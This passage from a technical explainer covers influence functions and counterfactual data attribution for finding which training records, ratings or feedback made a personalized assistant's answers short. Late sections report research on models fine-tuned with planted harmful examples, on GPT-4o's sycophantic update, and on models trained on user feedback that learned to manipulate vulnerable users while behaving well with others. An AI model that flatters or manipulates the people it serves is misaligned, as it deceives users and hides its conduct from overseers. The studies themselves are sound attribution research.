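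The summary is the most likely place to find the cause. On users unlike those in the training data, classification accuracy was 58.1% with the full profile, 56.2% with only the summary, 53.8% with only the retrieved records and 53.2% without personalization. The instructions for writing the summary require general patterns of behaviour and forbid specific examples, names and lists of topics, so a phrase such as "prefers brief replies" would not show which conversations it came from. As with any rewritten summary, the system would need to record the sources separately.

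*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) describes a related system that doesn't change the model's weights. The system converts a text profile of the user into a vector and places it in front of the request, as if it were an extra token. It multiplies the vector by a number α that the operator can set for each answer. Setting α to zero removes Mara's entire profile but leaves the system's other components in place, so an engineer can measure how much of the brevity comes from her history. To find the conversation responsible, the engineer still has to edit the history and rebuild the profile.

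## Testing whether influence scores can be trusted

Suppose an influence method has ranked the 405 records in Mara's history, and most of the top ten are answers she cut. A list of her ten shortest answers, which anyone could make by counting words, would look just as convincing. Before an auditor relies on the ranking, someone has to show that the top ten records shortened the assistant's answers more than other records did.

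### Checking a single ranking

The engineer leaves out the ten top-scored records, retrains the adapter and measures the answers again. As a control, the engineer repeats the test with ten random records, because removing almost any records changes an adapter a little. To check whether the scores were worth computing, the engineer also runs the test on the ten records that a text search such as BM25 rates closest to the test requests, and on the ten records with the shortest answers.

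Each version needs several training runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, because a single seed can suggest a trend that other seeds don't confirm. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry built from adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. With one seed, its error rate seemed to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. With three new seeds, the average error rates for the four training-set sizes ranged only from 3.97% to 4.07%. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) has a sensible protocol, which uses the same five seeds for every method and removes a new random set of examples for each seed.

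Here are invented results for Mara's adapter:

| Records left out | Average answer length over five seeds | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 words | 73–88 |
| Ten at random | 83 words | 74–92 |
| Ten closest in wording to the test requests | 86 words | 77–94 |
| Ten shortest answers | 118 words | 108–127 |
| Ten with the highest influence scores | 121 words | 112–131 |
| All of them (adapter detached) | 180 words | |

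Removing the ten highest-scoring records lengthens the answers by 41 words, compared with 3 words for ten random records, so the top ten do matter. But the scores are hardly better than sorting by length. Even with those ten removed, the answers are 59 words shorter than without the adapter, so more than half of the preference remains. The 25 training runs take less than nine minutes on a server, at about 20 seconds each.

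This tests the ten records as a group. Checking the scores of individual records takes far more runs. For each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 once on 1,024 passages and 50 more times with a different passage removed each time, for a total of 2,550 runs. The scores from LoGRA, a method that compresses gradients, had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects of removing each passage.

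The engineer can also plant a cause by taking the history of a user whose assistant isn't brief, shortening the answers in ten random records, training an adapter on the edited history and computing the scores. Ten records picked at random from the 405 would include at least one planted record only about 22% of the time, so finding eight among the ten highest-scoring records would be strong evidence that the method can detect such a cause. The planted cuts should be about as large as Mara's, because a method that finds one-word answers may miss answers that lost a paragraph. The engineer also has to confirm that the cuts made the new adapter's answers shorter, because otherwise there is no effect to trace.

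### Planted causes in 2024

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence scores using planted causes and got poor results. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on ordinary examples mixed with 20 examples of complying with harmful requests. The fine-tuned models then complied with about 90% of new harmful requests. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

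Researchers tested gradient similarity and two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian, DataInf and LiSSA. When half the examples were harmful, these methods ranked a harmful one first between 82.5% and 95% of the time. When only 20 in 250 were harmful, the rate for Llama 2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from guessing. RepSim, a simpler method that compares the model's internal signals at the end of each text without using gradients, ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time. With Mistral, RepSim's top-ranked example was harmful 96% of the time, but its top twenty included only 16% of the harmful examples.

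Li and colleagues give three explanations. First, an adapter's loss is nearly flat in most directions, so after damping the inverse Hessian is close to a constant, and the method reduces to gradient similarity. Second, training may not have reached a minimum. Third, changes in the weights may poorly predict changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights the same average distance, but harmless fine-tuning changed compliance with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and harmful fine-tuning changed it by 90.71.

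The third argument is less damaging than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the change in the weights by ∇φ and so depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The study also tested only quick approximations, and mostly compared their rankings with the planted categories rather than with the effects of removing examples.

### Models trained with and without a property

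Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first confirmed that certain training sentences affected a model's answers, then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly. They took a property of English, such as the rule that allows "the boy hurt himself" but not "the boy hurt herself", and filtered out the training sentences that showed it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each case, they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores showed the property.

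The models were versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The study compared gradient similarity, TrackStar (which estimates curvature from compressed gradients) and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction). Success depended heavily on the property:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("few cars", not "all cars") | 86% |
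| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 35% in one collection, 26% in Wikipedia |

Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a word search, found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on the rest. Without the BM25 results, a reader might have credited the influence methods with finding sentences that a word search finds more reliably.

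Many of the misses were related to the test case. For "the boy hurt himself", the method might select a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. Such sentences may have helped the model, so these percentages could understate the methods' accuracy. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove those sentences and retrain the model.

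These results all come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with one seed per setting. The percentages don't carry over to an adapter trained on a few hundred records. Mara's base model could already write short answers before it saw her history, and her adapter only made them more common. The engineer can still use the same experimental design, which takes much less compute with an adapter. Before looking for the individual records that caused the preference, the engineer can train a new adapter without any of the records that Mara shortened and check that it writes longer answers.

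### Errors that build up during training

In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow a model's training step by step. They compared the scores with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The largest correctable error came from formulas that assume plain gradient steps when the model was trained with AdamW. AdamW-influence is their correction. The table gives Spearman correlations for Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instruction examples:

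| Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helps at every rate, but the scores are good only at the lowest, where each step changes the model least. AdamW-influence approximates the effect of a small change as linear at each step. Bigger steps make this approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over later steps.

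As a result, scores are more reliable for examples used late in training. If the software trains on Mara's records in date order, the score for an edit from last week is more reliable than the score for one from last year, so an old edit missing from the top ten is weak evidence that it didn't matter. Training on the history several times complicates this, because each record then has both early and late effects.

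Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89, though only in small image classifiers. If it works for adapters too, an engineer could use it to choose which records to test by retraining.

### Habits without a few responsible examples

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) studies general habits, which are closer to Mara's short answers. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples to turn a partly trained model, OLMo 3 7B, into an assistant. They looked at seven habits, including using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

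Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusals of harmful requests, but for the other behaviors it was generally no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such wording less. Deleting the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type, a surprising result that needs repeating on other data.

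The methods did work when the researchers planted a concentrated cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 18.72% of test questions, an effect called emergent misalignment because the harm spreads beyond the subject of the training data. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Risky advice among the removed examples | Harmful answers after retraining |
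|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Similar changes in internal signals during training | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Classifier on the model's internal signals | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model that reads each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method in the next row, but left about twice as many harmful answers. Counting the planted examples a method finds therefore can't replace retraining. The best method was also the easiest to understand, and an engineer could have a language model read all 405 of Mara's records in a few minutes.

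Rosser and Lee suspect that the partly trained model already had an assistant-like manner that included the general habits, and that almost any assistant data brings it out. Training only on coding problems produced all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker. If an adapter trained only on Mara's coding requests shortens answers to restaurant questions as much as the full adapter does, no particular ten records caused the brevity. The engineer should also train an adapter on another user's history. If that adapter also shortens answers, the brevity may come from the training procedure rather than from anything Mara did.

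### Deleting an example or rewriting it

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues asked whether influence functions pick the wrong examples or deleting examples is too weak a test. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected how often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples (2.5% of the data), doubled their weight, or kept the requests and rewrote the answers.

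Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting their answers had large effects in the intended direction, generally larger than rewriting random examples. Tracing refusals of harmful requests in the largest model gave a similar pattern. On the WildGuard safety test, the model scored 0.937 before any change. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal most should have lowered the score, but it rose to 0.947. Rewriting those examples to comply lowered it to 0.514, while rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.677. Rewriting the selected examples had the larger effect on four of the five tests of harmful requests, but on the fifth, rewriting random ones lowered the score further (to 0.520, against 0.567).

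Deleting an example may have little effect because other examples teach the same thing, while rewriting its answer pushes the model the other way. A large effect from rewriting therefore shows that editing the example is a good way to change the model. It doesn't establish that the original answer caused the behaviour, because the new answer has an effect of its own.

Mara's edits are a special case. If she hadn't cut an answer, the record would still exist, with the longer answer in it. Deleting the record tests what would have happened without the whole exchange, whereas restoring the uncut answer tests the effect of her edit. The influence formula can estimate this too. If *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is the gradient for the cut answer and *g*′<sub>*j*</sub> the gradient for the uncut one, both at the trained weights, then

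change in φ from restoring the answer ≈ ∇φ · *H*<sup>−1</sup>(*g*<sub>*j*</sub> − *g*′<sub>*j*</sub>)

The estimate has the same weaknesses as other influence scores, so the engineer should confirm it by retraining with the uncut answers. Both the estimate and the retraining require the company to have kept the assistant's original drafts.

### Choosing what to trace

An influence score depends on what the engineer decides to trace, and many studies trace the loss on a single answer. Tracing the loss on a short answer about tax deadlines could bring up Mara's other tax questions, whether their answers were short or long. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concept Influence* from a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When the researchers traced the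 loss on this answer, the most influential themes in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

Their alternative is to trace a trait inside the model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *persona vector* is a direction among these numbers that stands for a trait such as flattery. To find one, researchers can have a model answer the same questions with and without the trait, average the activations for each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and also used them to identify training data that would strengthen a trait.

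Concept Influence combines such a direction with the influence formula. If *v* is the direction and *a*(*x*) the activations for a test text *x*, it uses *v* · *a*(*x*) in place of the loss:

score of example *j* = ∇(*v* · *a*(*x*)) · *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>*j*</sub>

The paper also derives two shortcuts that need no gradients. *Projection difference* measures how much further the training answer lies along *v* than the model's own answer to the same request. *Vector filter* measures only how far the training answer lies along *v*. For 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57, compared with about 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for standard influence functions. The last two figures don't include the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

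Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by removing examples and retraining. They used LoRA to fine-tune two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four data sets, each half ordinary and half bad (extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic). A language model then rated the retrained models' answers for "evil" and for sycophancy, or flattering agreement. Concept Influence outperformed standard influence functions across the data sets and both traits. The shortcuts often did almost as well, but were unreliable when the training data looked nothing like the trait, as with arithmetic mistakes and "evil".

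The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations with only 2–3% toxic content. When the researchers kept a very small share of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the standard method, though within the margin of error. Vector filter did best there. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full data, and the same score for following instructions. The paper's summary describes the methods as comparable, which seems the safer reading.

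### A direction for brevity

For Mara, an engineer could have the base model answer a few hundred requests twice, once briefly and once at length, and subtract the average activations for the long answers from those for the brief ones. Using the same requests for both sets keeps their subject matter from affecting the difference. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations should shorten its answers to new requests. If it makes them curt or vague instead, the engineer has found a different trait. Kowal and colleagues didn't test brevity, and a single direction may not capture what makes the model stop writing.

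The gain over φ might also be small, because φ compares a short and a long answer to each of twenty requests, which already cancels out much of the effect of subject matter. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar comparison between correct and incorrect sentences and found it essential for two of their four points of grammar.

Short records are a problem for both approaches. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same size, and 22% of the top-ranked sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. With the same scaling, Mara's short answers could rank high just because they are short, and the list would still match what the engineer expected. Recomputing the scores without the scaling would show how much the ranking depends on it.

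The two approaches may well produce different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on text embeddings. Methods that use the same kind of information agreed more often about which of two examples mattered more, so agreement between two gradient methods is weak confirmation. BM25 often matched repeated instructions in the prompts, which makes it a poor guide to Mara's history if the software wraps every record in the same template. Where the lists disagree, the engineer can retrain the model twice, leaving out the records from one list each time, and see which removal lengthens the answers more.

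## Tracing ratings when answers shape later feedback

Mara gave several long answers a thumbs-down, and the assistant's answers later became short. The influence scores so far treated each record in her history as a request paired with the answer she kept. Ratings need different treatment because the model shouldn't learn to write answers she disliked. A rating can also change which answers the assistant writes next, and therefore which answers Mara rates.

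### How a rating becomes a training signal

Developers often collect feedback by asking people to choose between two answers to the same request. They then train a *reward model*, which predicts people's ratings by giving each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Training minimizes this loss for each pair:

ℓ = −log σ( *r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer) ), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

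The σ term is the predicted probability of the choice the person actually made. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

Developers then train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the assistant from moving too far from the original model.

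Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. The loss is the same, but β log(*P*(answer) / *P*<sub>original</sub>(answer)) replaces the score.

A thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing it with another. Some methods need only a yes or no for each answer, and a company can also train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

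### Influence on a reward model

The influence formula works for comparisons with two substitutions. The gradient *g*<sub>*j*</sub> now comes from the pairwise loss, and φ is something the reward model computes. To study brevity, an engineer could use

φ<sub>*r*</sub> = average of [ *r*(*x*, short answer) − *r*(*x*, long answer) ]

A comparison's effect on φ<sub>*r*</sub> doesn't by itself explain the assistant's behaviour. In theory, if reinforcement learning runs to its optimum, the odds of a short answer over a long one equal the original model's odds multiplied by exp((*r*<sub>short</sub> − *r*<sub>long</sub>)/β). A comparison that raises this difference in scores by 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 2.7 if β is 0.1, but only by about 1.1 if β is 1. Real training stops before the optimum and often uses several reward signals, so an engineer who wants to know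 what a comparison did to the assistant has to retrain the reward model without it and then train the assistant again.

With DPO, the engineer can go back to measuring the assistant's own probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out the influence of one pair. Its gradient is

*g*<sub>*j*</sub> = −β(1 − σ(Δ)) × [ ∇log *P*(chosen) − ∇log *P*(rejected) ]

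where Δ is how strongly the model already prefers the chosen answer, compared with the original model. When Δ is large, the gradient is close to zero. A choice that taught the model a lot early in training can therefore get a low score at the end, because the model has already learned it.

Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs for two small models, split them into three equal groups by score, and continued training on each group. Training on the middle group steadily lowered the loss on new pairs, while training on the highest-scoring group lowered it at first but later raised it. The researchers think high scores can reflect a close fit to the particular pairs used for scoring. They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another, so scores for one version of Mara's assistant may not apply to the next.

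### Finding biased choices

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of influence scores on ratings. They used 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They made two versions of the data, flipping 6.56% of the choices to favour the longer answer in one and 4.17% to favour the more flattering answer in the other. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA as a reward model on each version and checked whether influence scores could identify the flipped choices.

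The scores measured how much each comparison changed the loss on a separate validation set. The researchers looked for bias towards long answers using 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was helpful and short, and for flattery using 171 in which it was helpful and objective. They treated comparisons that raised the loss on either set as possible sources of that bias.

For the influence scores, the AUC (the chance that a flipped comparison got a more suspicious score than an unflipped one) was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Other scoring methods, such as distance from the validation examples, reached about 0.6. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which answer was more helpful. At the same false alarm rate, the influence scores detected more flipped comparisons than either model. For length, the margin was 5.3 percentage points over GPT-4o and 25.6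 over Gemini 1.5 Pro. For flattery, the margins were 14.8 and 11.9 points.

An AUC of 0.80 is useful for cleaning a data set but weak for identifying a single rating. About 984 comparisons were flipped towards length and 14,016 were not. On average, a flipped comparison ranked below a fifth of the unflipped ones, or about 2,800.

The researchers also scored the original data, with no labels flipped. People reviewed the 100 comparisons that the length test ranked as most harmful and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Of 100 random comparisons, they judged 13 mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the suspect comparisons and retraining made the reward model more accurate on the validation sets, which is better evidence of an effect than the ranking alone. These results all concern the reward model, and the researchers didn't train an assistant with it.

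The validation set largely determines what the scores can detect. When Min and colleagues drew the validation set from a different data set, the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.620. But a well-matched set can be small, and about 50 comparisons were enough. To look for the ratings behind Mara's short answers, an engineer could write 50 pairs in the style of her own requests, each with a complete answer that should be preferred to an overly short one. The most suspicious ratings would be those that made the reward model worse at choosing the complete answer. Pairs about general helpfulness would probably identify ratings that were bad for other reasons.

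### One rating among millions

Mara's ratings might have gone into the shared model's training instead of an adapter. If a reward model learns from ten million equally weighted ratings, each contributes a ten-millionth of the loss. The effect of removing one rating would be too small to distinguish from the differences between training runs with different seeds.

The company may also be unable to tell which ratings were hers. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years but removes the link to the user's ID before using it. This protects Mara's privacy but makes it much harder to exclude all her ratings together. An engineer might still find a conversation by searching for its text, if Mara had kept a copy and the company allowed the search.

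The combined effect of many ratings is easier to see. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Although the effect was large and OpenAI had full access to the training data, it offers only an early assessment of what each change contributed.

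Pooled ratings can also produce behaviour that looks personal. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated users' feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If an assistant manipulated Mara in a similar way, hiding her notes could stop it, and an auditor might conclude that the assistant had learned the behaviour from her history. Her notes would have triggered the behaviour, but the assistant would have learned it from other people's ratings.

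### How an early rating changes later ones

In a user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants rated either an assistant that adjusted to their feedback or one that stayed the same. Those with the adaptive assistant often noticed it using their earlier feedback, while several with the unchanging one said their ratings didn't seem to matter. People who think their ratings are pointless may give fewer of them.

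Better answers can also lead to harder requests. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example of two models that help users write emails. The newer model is at least as good at every kind of email and much better at difficult ones. For those, 70% of its drafts are usable, compared with 30% of the older model's. Its excellent first drafts encourage most users to try something difficult next, while the older model's users mostly stay with routine emails. Over two requests, 81.1% of the newer model's drafts are usable, compared with 86.65% of the older model's. If both models had received the same requests, the newer one would have scored higher.

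An adapter that learns every night can go wrong quickly in such a loop. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do shopping tasks for a simulated user, while a separate model used the user's reactions to choose which attempts were worth learning from. One version of that separate model mistook polite remarks from users who had given up for signs of success. In three of the five runs with that version, the assistant collapsed after training on those mistakes on the first night. The damage then affected its later attempts and the user's reactions to them.

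A similar loop can affect a shared model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse training that repeatedly retrains the reward model on feedback about the assistant's newest answers. The assistant can learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can strengthen the error. The usual training method doesn't account for how the assistant's current answers will change the reward model later.

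### Two ways to remove a rating

To ask what would have happened without an early rating, an engineer has to decide what to do with everything that came after it. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two counterfactuals:

- *Fixed-log replay* changes one interaction's effect on learning but keeps all later interactions as they happened.
- *Recollection* changes one interaction's effect on learning and lets later interactions unfold differently.

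In both cases the rating still happened, but the assistant didn't learn from it. If later interactions don't depend on what the assistant has learned, both cases give the same result on average, so the difference rarely comes up when a model trains on existing text.

Leave-one-out retraining of Mara's adapter is a fixed-log replay because the rest of her history stays the same. MAGIC and the other influence methods for adapters also estimate this kind of fixed-log effect.

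### A rating with opposite effects

The two counterfactuals can disagree about whether a rating made an answer more or less likely. Rege proves this with a *bandit*, a learning problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and gets feedback only on the one it chose. Here the options are a short answer and a long one, and *p* is the chance of a short one. After a thumbs-up, the program changes the log-odds of a short answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as follows:

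- after a short answer, it adds η/*p*;
- after a long answer, it subtracts η/(1 − *p*).

Dividing by the option's probability makes up for how rarely the program learns about an unlikely option. Nothing changes unless the user gives a thumbs-up.

Consider a user who is easier to please than Mara and gives a thumbs-up to every short answer and 90% of long ones. The program starts with *p* at 25%. Its first answer is short and gets a thumbs-up. With η at 0.275, this raises *p* to 50%. The program then writes a second answer and learns from the user's response with η at 1.5. The table compares what happens with and without learning from the first thumbs-up:

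| Second answer | Chance of this, with the first rating | Final *p*, with the first rating | Chance of this, without it | Final *p*, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, thumbs-up | 50% | 95.3% | 25% | 99.3% |
| Long, thumbs-up | 45% | 4.7% | 67.5% | 4.3% |
| Long, no thumbs-up | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 25% |

With the first rating, the final chance of a short answer averages 52.3%:

0.50 × 95.3% + 0.45 × 4.7% + 0.05 × 50% = 52.3%

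Fixed-log replay uses the final values without the rating but keeps the original chances of each second interaction:

0.50 × 99.3% + 0.45 × 4.3% + 0.05 × 25% = 52.8%

Recollection changes those chances too:

0.25 × 99.3% + 0.675 × 4.3% + 0.075 × 25% = 29.6%

Removing the thumbs-up for a short answer makes short answers very slightly more likely according to fixed-log replay, but about 23 percentage points less likely according to recollection. The increase in fixed-log replay comes from the division by *p*. Without the first rating, *p* is still 25% when the second answer arrives, so a thumbs-up for a short answer adds 6 to the log-odds instead of 3. The replay includes this larger step but does not account for a second short answer having been only half as likely.

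Rege's proof covers a slight change in the first rating's weight, and removing the rating completely gives the same signs in this example. The reversal needs a large second learning step and a user who likes the two options almost equally, so it may be rare in practice.

### Why logs are not always enough

Rege proves that better records are not enough, in general, to work out the result of recollection, even for someone who knows the chance of every possible continuation and the result of a fixed-log replay for each one.

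The proof builds a set of cases that look identical in the logs. Let θ be the assistant's state after the first rating, with θ = 0 if the assistant learned from the rating normally and θ = −1 if it didn't. In the second round, the user asks for more detail with probability σ(γθ), where γ measures how strongly the user reacts to the assistant's state. The final assistant gives details if the user asked for them and is brief otherwise.

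With normal learning, θ is 0, so the user asks for more detail half the time whatever γ is. Fixed-log replay finds no effect from the first rating, because the final assistant depends only on the second interaction. But if the assistant hadn't learned from the first rating, a user with γ = 2 would have asked for more detail 12% of the time, and a user with γ = −2 would have asked 88% of the time. The first rating's influence under re-collection is γ/4, but the logs contain no information about γ because they record only how the user responded to the assistant that learned normally.

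Recollection can be recovered from logs under certain conditions:

- What the assistant learns affects later interactions only through the answers it chooses. Mara can react to those answers, but the log has to include everything she reacts to.
- The engineer knows how the assistant learns and can calculate the probability of each logged answer with and without the rating.
- Anything that could have happened without the rating also had some chance of happening with it.
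- The engineer can calculate the final tendency being measured.

The engineer then gives each possible continuation a weight:

weight = product over later answers of *P*(answer without the rating) / *P*(answer with the rating)

In the bandit, a short second answer has a weight of 0.25/0.50, or 0.5, and a long one has a weight of 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. Applying these weights to the fixed-log results gives 29.6%, the same figure as recollection gives.

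A personal assistant can easily fail these conditions. If Mara's adapter no longer produces any long answers, her log can't show how she would have rated them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which covers assistants that offer help unprompted, calls this selective feedback. It notes that counterfactual evaluation needs the logged probabilities of the system's choices. A company that saved only the text of each answer would have to recompute those probabilities with the exact model that generated it.

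The weights also become unreliable over a long history. If each of 20 later answers had a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, 1,000 logged histories would give an estimate about as precise as 12 unweighted ones. The calculation also averages over many histories that begin the same way, but Mara has only one. The company could pool users whose histories begin similarly, but the result would then describe people like Mara rather than Mara herself.

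Fixed-log replay is a good approximation when the assistant learns slowly. Rege proves that the difference between the two influences shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no option becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The influences themselves shrink roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so at low rates the difference is small relative to them. An adapter that can collapse after one night of training does not meet these conditions.

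### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem on a much larger scale, because the model generates its own training examples. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, the model generates a batch of answers, receives rewards for them and takes several training steps before generating the next batch.

Many attribution methods use only the current batch. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each answer by its gradient similarity to a set of good solutions, then drop the answers with negative scores. This generally gave better results than ordinary PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems. But the score covers only one update, so it doesn't measure how that update affects later batches.

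A sample's long-term effect can have the opposite sign from its short-term effect. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a simulated Moon landing in which a training sample looked harmful over a short period but improved the final model. The paper's method aims to estimate the long-term effect, which is how the final model would change under recollection, where one sample is removed and the model generates different data from then on.

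To estimate this without retraining, RL-IF follows a small change in the weights, Δ, through each later training step:

Δ<sub>after</sub> = *A*Δ<sub>before</sub> + *B*Δ<sub>start</sub>

Here *A* describes how the step carries forward an existing change when the data stay the same. Δ<sub>start</sub> is the change at the beginning of the round, when the model generated the batch. *B* describes how the resulting difference in data affects the step. The full version of RL-IF keeps both terms and estimates recollection. RL-IF-opt, a version that needs less computation, leaves out *B* and so estimates fixed-log replay.

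Liu and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated robots, using newly generated data whenever they retrained. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, full version | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The two versions performed almost identically, so the change in later data seems to have mattered little. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which gave the data little time to change, and all the scores were low. The researchers warn that the result "need not hold universally".

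They also used RL-IF-opt to filter training data for a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that was learning to write less toxic text. Filtering made training more than three times as fast on average. A classifier supplied the rewards in this experiment, so there was no user who might change their requests or become harder to please. RL-IF can handle changes in the model's own answers, but applying it to Mara would also require an account of how her messages and ratings depend on those answers.

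### Mara's ratings of long answers

The two counterfactuals can differ greatly even when they agree on the direction. Suppose Mara's adapter learns after every rating and starts by writing long answers 80% of the time. Each thumbs-down for a long answer halves that chance. Mara gives every long answer a thumbs-down and never rates short ones.

The first answer is long, and her thumbs-down lowers the chance of another to 40%. After ten more answers, the chance averages 10.7%. These are the effects of removing that first rating:

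| | Final chance of a long answer | Effect of removing the first rating |
|---|---|---|
| With the first rating | 10.7% | |
| Without it, fixed-log replay | 21.4% | 10.7 points |
| Without it, recollection | 11.8% | 1.1 points |

Fixed-log replay without Mara's first rating leaves out one halving, so the final chance of a long answer doubles. If her feedback were re-collected without that rating, the assistant would keep writing long answers for a little while, and she would almost certainly give one a thumbs-down soon. Her first rating therefore made little difference, because her dislike of long answers would have led to the same result anyway.

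The opposite could happen if she had pressed the button by accident. The assistant would then have written fewer long answers, and she would have had fewer chances to show that she liked them. One mistaken rating could therefore matter far more than it appears to in a fixed-log replay.

If the company plans to delete the first rating and retrain the adapter on the rest of her history, fixed-log replay gives the right prediction, 21.4%. If Mara wants to know whether she would have ended up with short answers anyway, she is asking about recollection. In its first statement about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described a related oversight. It had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

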